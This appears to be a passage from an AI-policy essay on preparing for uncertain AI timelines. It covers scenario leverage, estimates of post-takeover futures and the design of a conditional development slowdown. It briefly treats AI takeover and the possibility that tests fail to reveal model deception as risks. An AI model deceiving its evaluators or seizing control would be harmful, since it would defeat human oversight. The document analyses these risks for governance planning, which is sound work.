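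In November 2025, the two sides listed what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. Neither would let current AI control critical systems on its own, and both want governments to watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving in secret. Agreement between people with such different expectations is good evidence that these measures are robust.

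### Concentrating on the scenarios where effort counts most

Another approach is to prepare mainly for the scenario in which one's work would do the most good. Forethought calls the amount of good one's work would do in a scenario that scenario's leverage. People using this approach decide where to work by multiplying each scenario's leverage by its probability. Preparing for a scenario this way is different from trying to bring it about.

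Forethought compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that the earliest date has the most leverage, because the risk of AI taking over is higher and fewer people are working to prevent it. Safety researchers are also unusually close to the current leading companies. But later dates give researchers time to learn more and attract more people and money. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of growth at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

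Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Two Forethought researchers estimated the chance that, without an AI takeover, the future would be close to the best possible.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Second researcher | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The figures for 2027 are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a fast takeoff could give a handful of people control of nearly everything, and those for 2045 are lower mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by then. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in 2027 than in 2035.

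Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may do best to prepare for 2045.

The probability of each date can reverse such a choice. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if the date is 2027 but by only 1 point if it is 2035. Based on the first row of the table, her work would add 0.42 points (2 × 0.21) to the chance of a near-best future if the date is 2027 and 0.27 points if it is 2035. But if she gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 a 40% chance, the expected gains are 0.084 and 0.108 points, so she should prepare for 2035. The two researchers admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their method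 is more useful than their numbers.

Aiming at one scenario goes wrong when people choose it because their plan works there. A planner might assume that AGI will come after 2035, that takeoff will be slow, that rivals will agree to slow down and that tests will reveal any deception. Each assumption may seem reasonable, but if each has a 60% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 13%. To match a plan that works equally well everywhere, a plan that works only in that world has to do nearly eight times as much good there. The odds are better if the assumptions tend to hold together. If the first has a 60% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 31%.

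Planners can easily overlook how much a plan depends on its assumptions because they add them one at a time. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They think preparing for inconvenient futures often produces tools that also work in easier conditions.

### Designing a conditional slowdown

None of the measures that both sides listed would directly slow AI down. To keep that option open, a government could prepare a slowdown now and begin it only if the evidence justifies it. This is a form of slowing later, which did well in the comparison of regrets only when it was reliable enough, so the details matter. The next table uses invented rules to show what a complete plan would have to specify.

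| Question | Example of a rule | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people measure? | AI's share of AI research, the speed of progress and dangerous abilities | Company tests and some outside evaluations | A common limit |
| Who decides? | A regulator, advised by evaluators who work inside the companies | Each company decides for itself | A body with authority over all leading developers |
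| What stops? | Larger training runs and the use of new models to build better ones | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and postponed training run | A shared definition, and audited records of compute |
| For how long? | 30 days automatically, then up to 90 days at a time | Company pauses lasting weeks | Rules for extending a pause |
| What ends it? | Evaluators confirm that companies have fixed the problem, and limits then rise in steps | Anthropic's promise to wait longer if its safety work isn't ready | Common conditions for restarting |

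The biggest gap is the lack of an agreed limit. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies agree on measuring but not on where the limit should be. Measurement is also uncertain. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from well below twice the earlier pace of progress to well above it, so a rule that took effect at that pace would be useless at present. It would be safer to require two different signs, such as a high share of automated research and a failed safety test. Serious incidents are easier to count. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that AI companies could define success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash.

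Company safety frameworks come closest to a real trigger because, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, they require stronger protections once a model shows a particular dangerous ability, whether or not the company has released it. But companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Laws still focus on disclosure and testing, and in the United States Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action even on the transparency and auditing that both sides support.

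An automatic 30-day stop followed by a deliberate decision would avoid some of the problems with tripwires. The stop would begin without officials having to agree on what the warning meant, and a false alarm would cause only 30 days of delay. If three alarms in four were false, each useful stop would come with three months of unnecessary delay. Some people would accept that delay and others would find it far too long, so governments should decide whether it is acceptable before the first alarm.

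The plan also has to specify which activities continue. Companies could keep serving customers, fixing security flaws and doing safety research. If they also kept adding chips, capability could jump when a long slowdown ended, which is why the limits in the example rise in steps.

Rivals abroad are harder to plan for. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. No such agreement exists, so a government could prepare two versions of a pause, one short enough for its companies to keep their lead and a longer one that starts only when other countries join.

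### Where robust options fall short

Measures that almost everyone accepts tend to be popular because they restrict very little. For example, testers can show that a model is dangerous, but they cannot stop a company from training the next one unless they have the power to do so. The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but most of the harms that resilience addresses could occur without extinction, and better testing helps against those harms as well as extinction. His argument supports adding stronger measures but does not justify dropping the robust ones.

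Preparation may also take too long. Suppose a government begins a two-year programme in January 2027 to train inspectors. Going by Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AI will outdo every human expert, the chance that the inspectors arrive too late is between one in five and better than even. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and recommend starting immediately with whatever people can do fastest. Protecting whistleblowers, for instance, might take one new law, while building a corps of inspectors takes years.

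Robust options can also become an excuse for indecision. A government can fund experts and tests every year, say truthfully that it is preparing, and never decide whether AI development should slow down, leaving companies to set the pace.

Governments often neglect resilience too. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislatures, agencies and whole industries to work together, whereas restricting a few AI companies is simpler and more satisfying. They expect governments that put off building resilience to end up imposing harsher and less effective controls. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) may persuade officials who worry mainly about falling behind, because it presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

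Deadlines would make it harder to use preparation as a reason for delay. For example, if a testing centre is due to open in January 2028, a government could commit to deciding by then which test results would lead it to order a stop.
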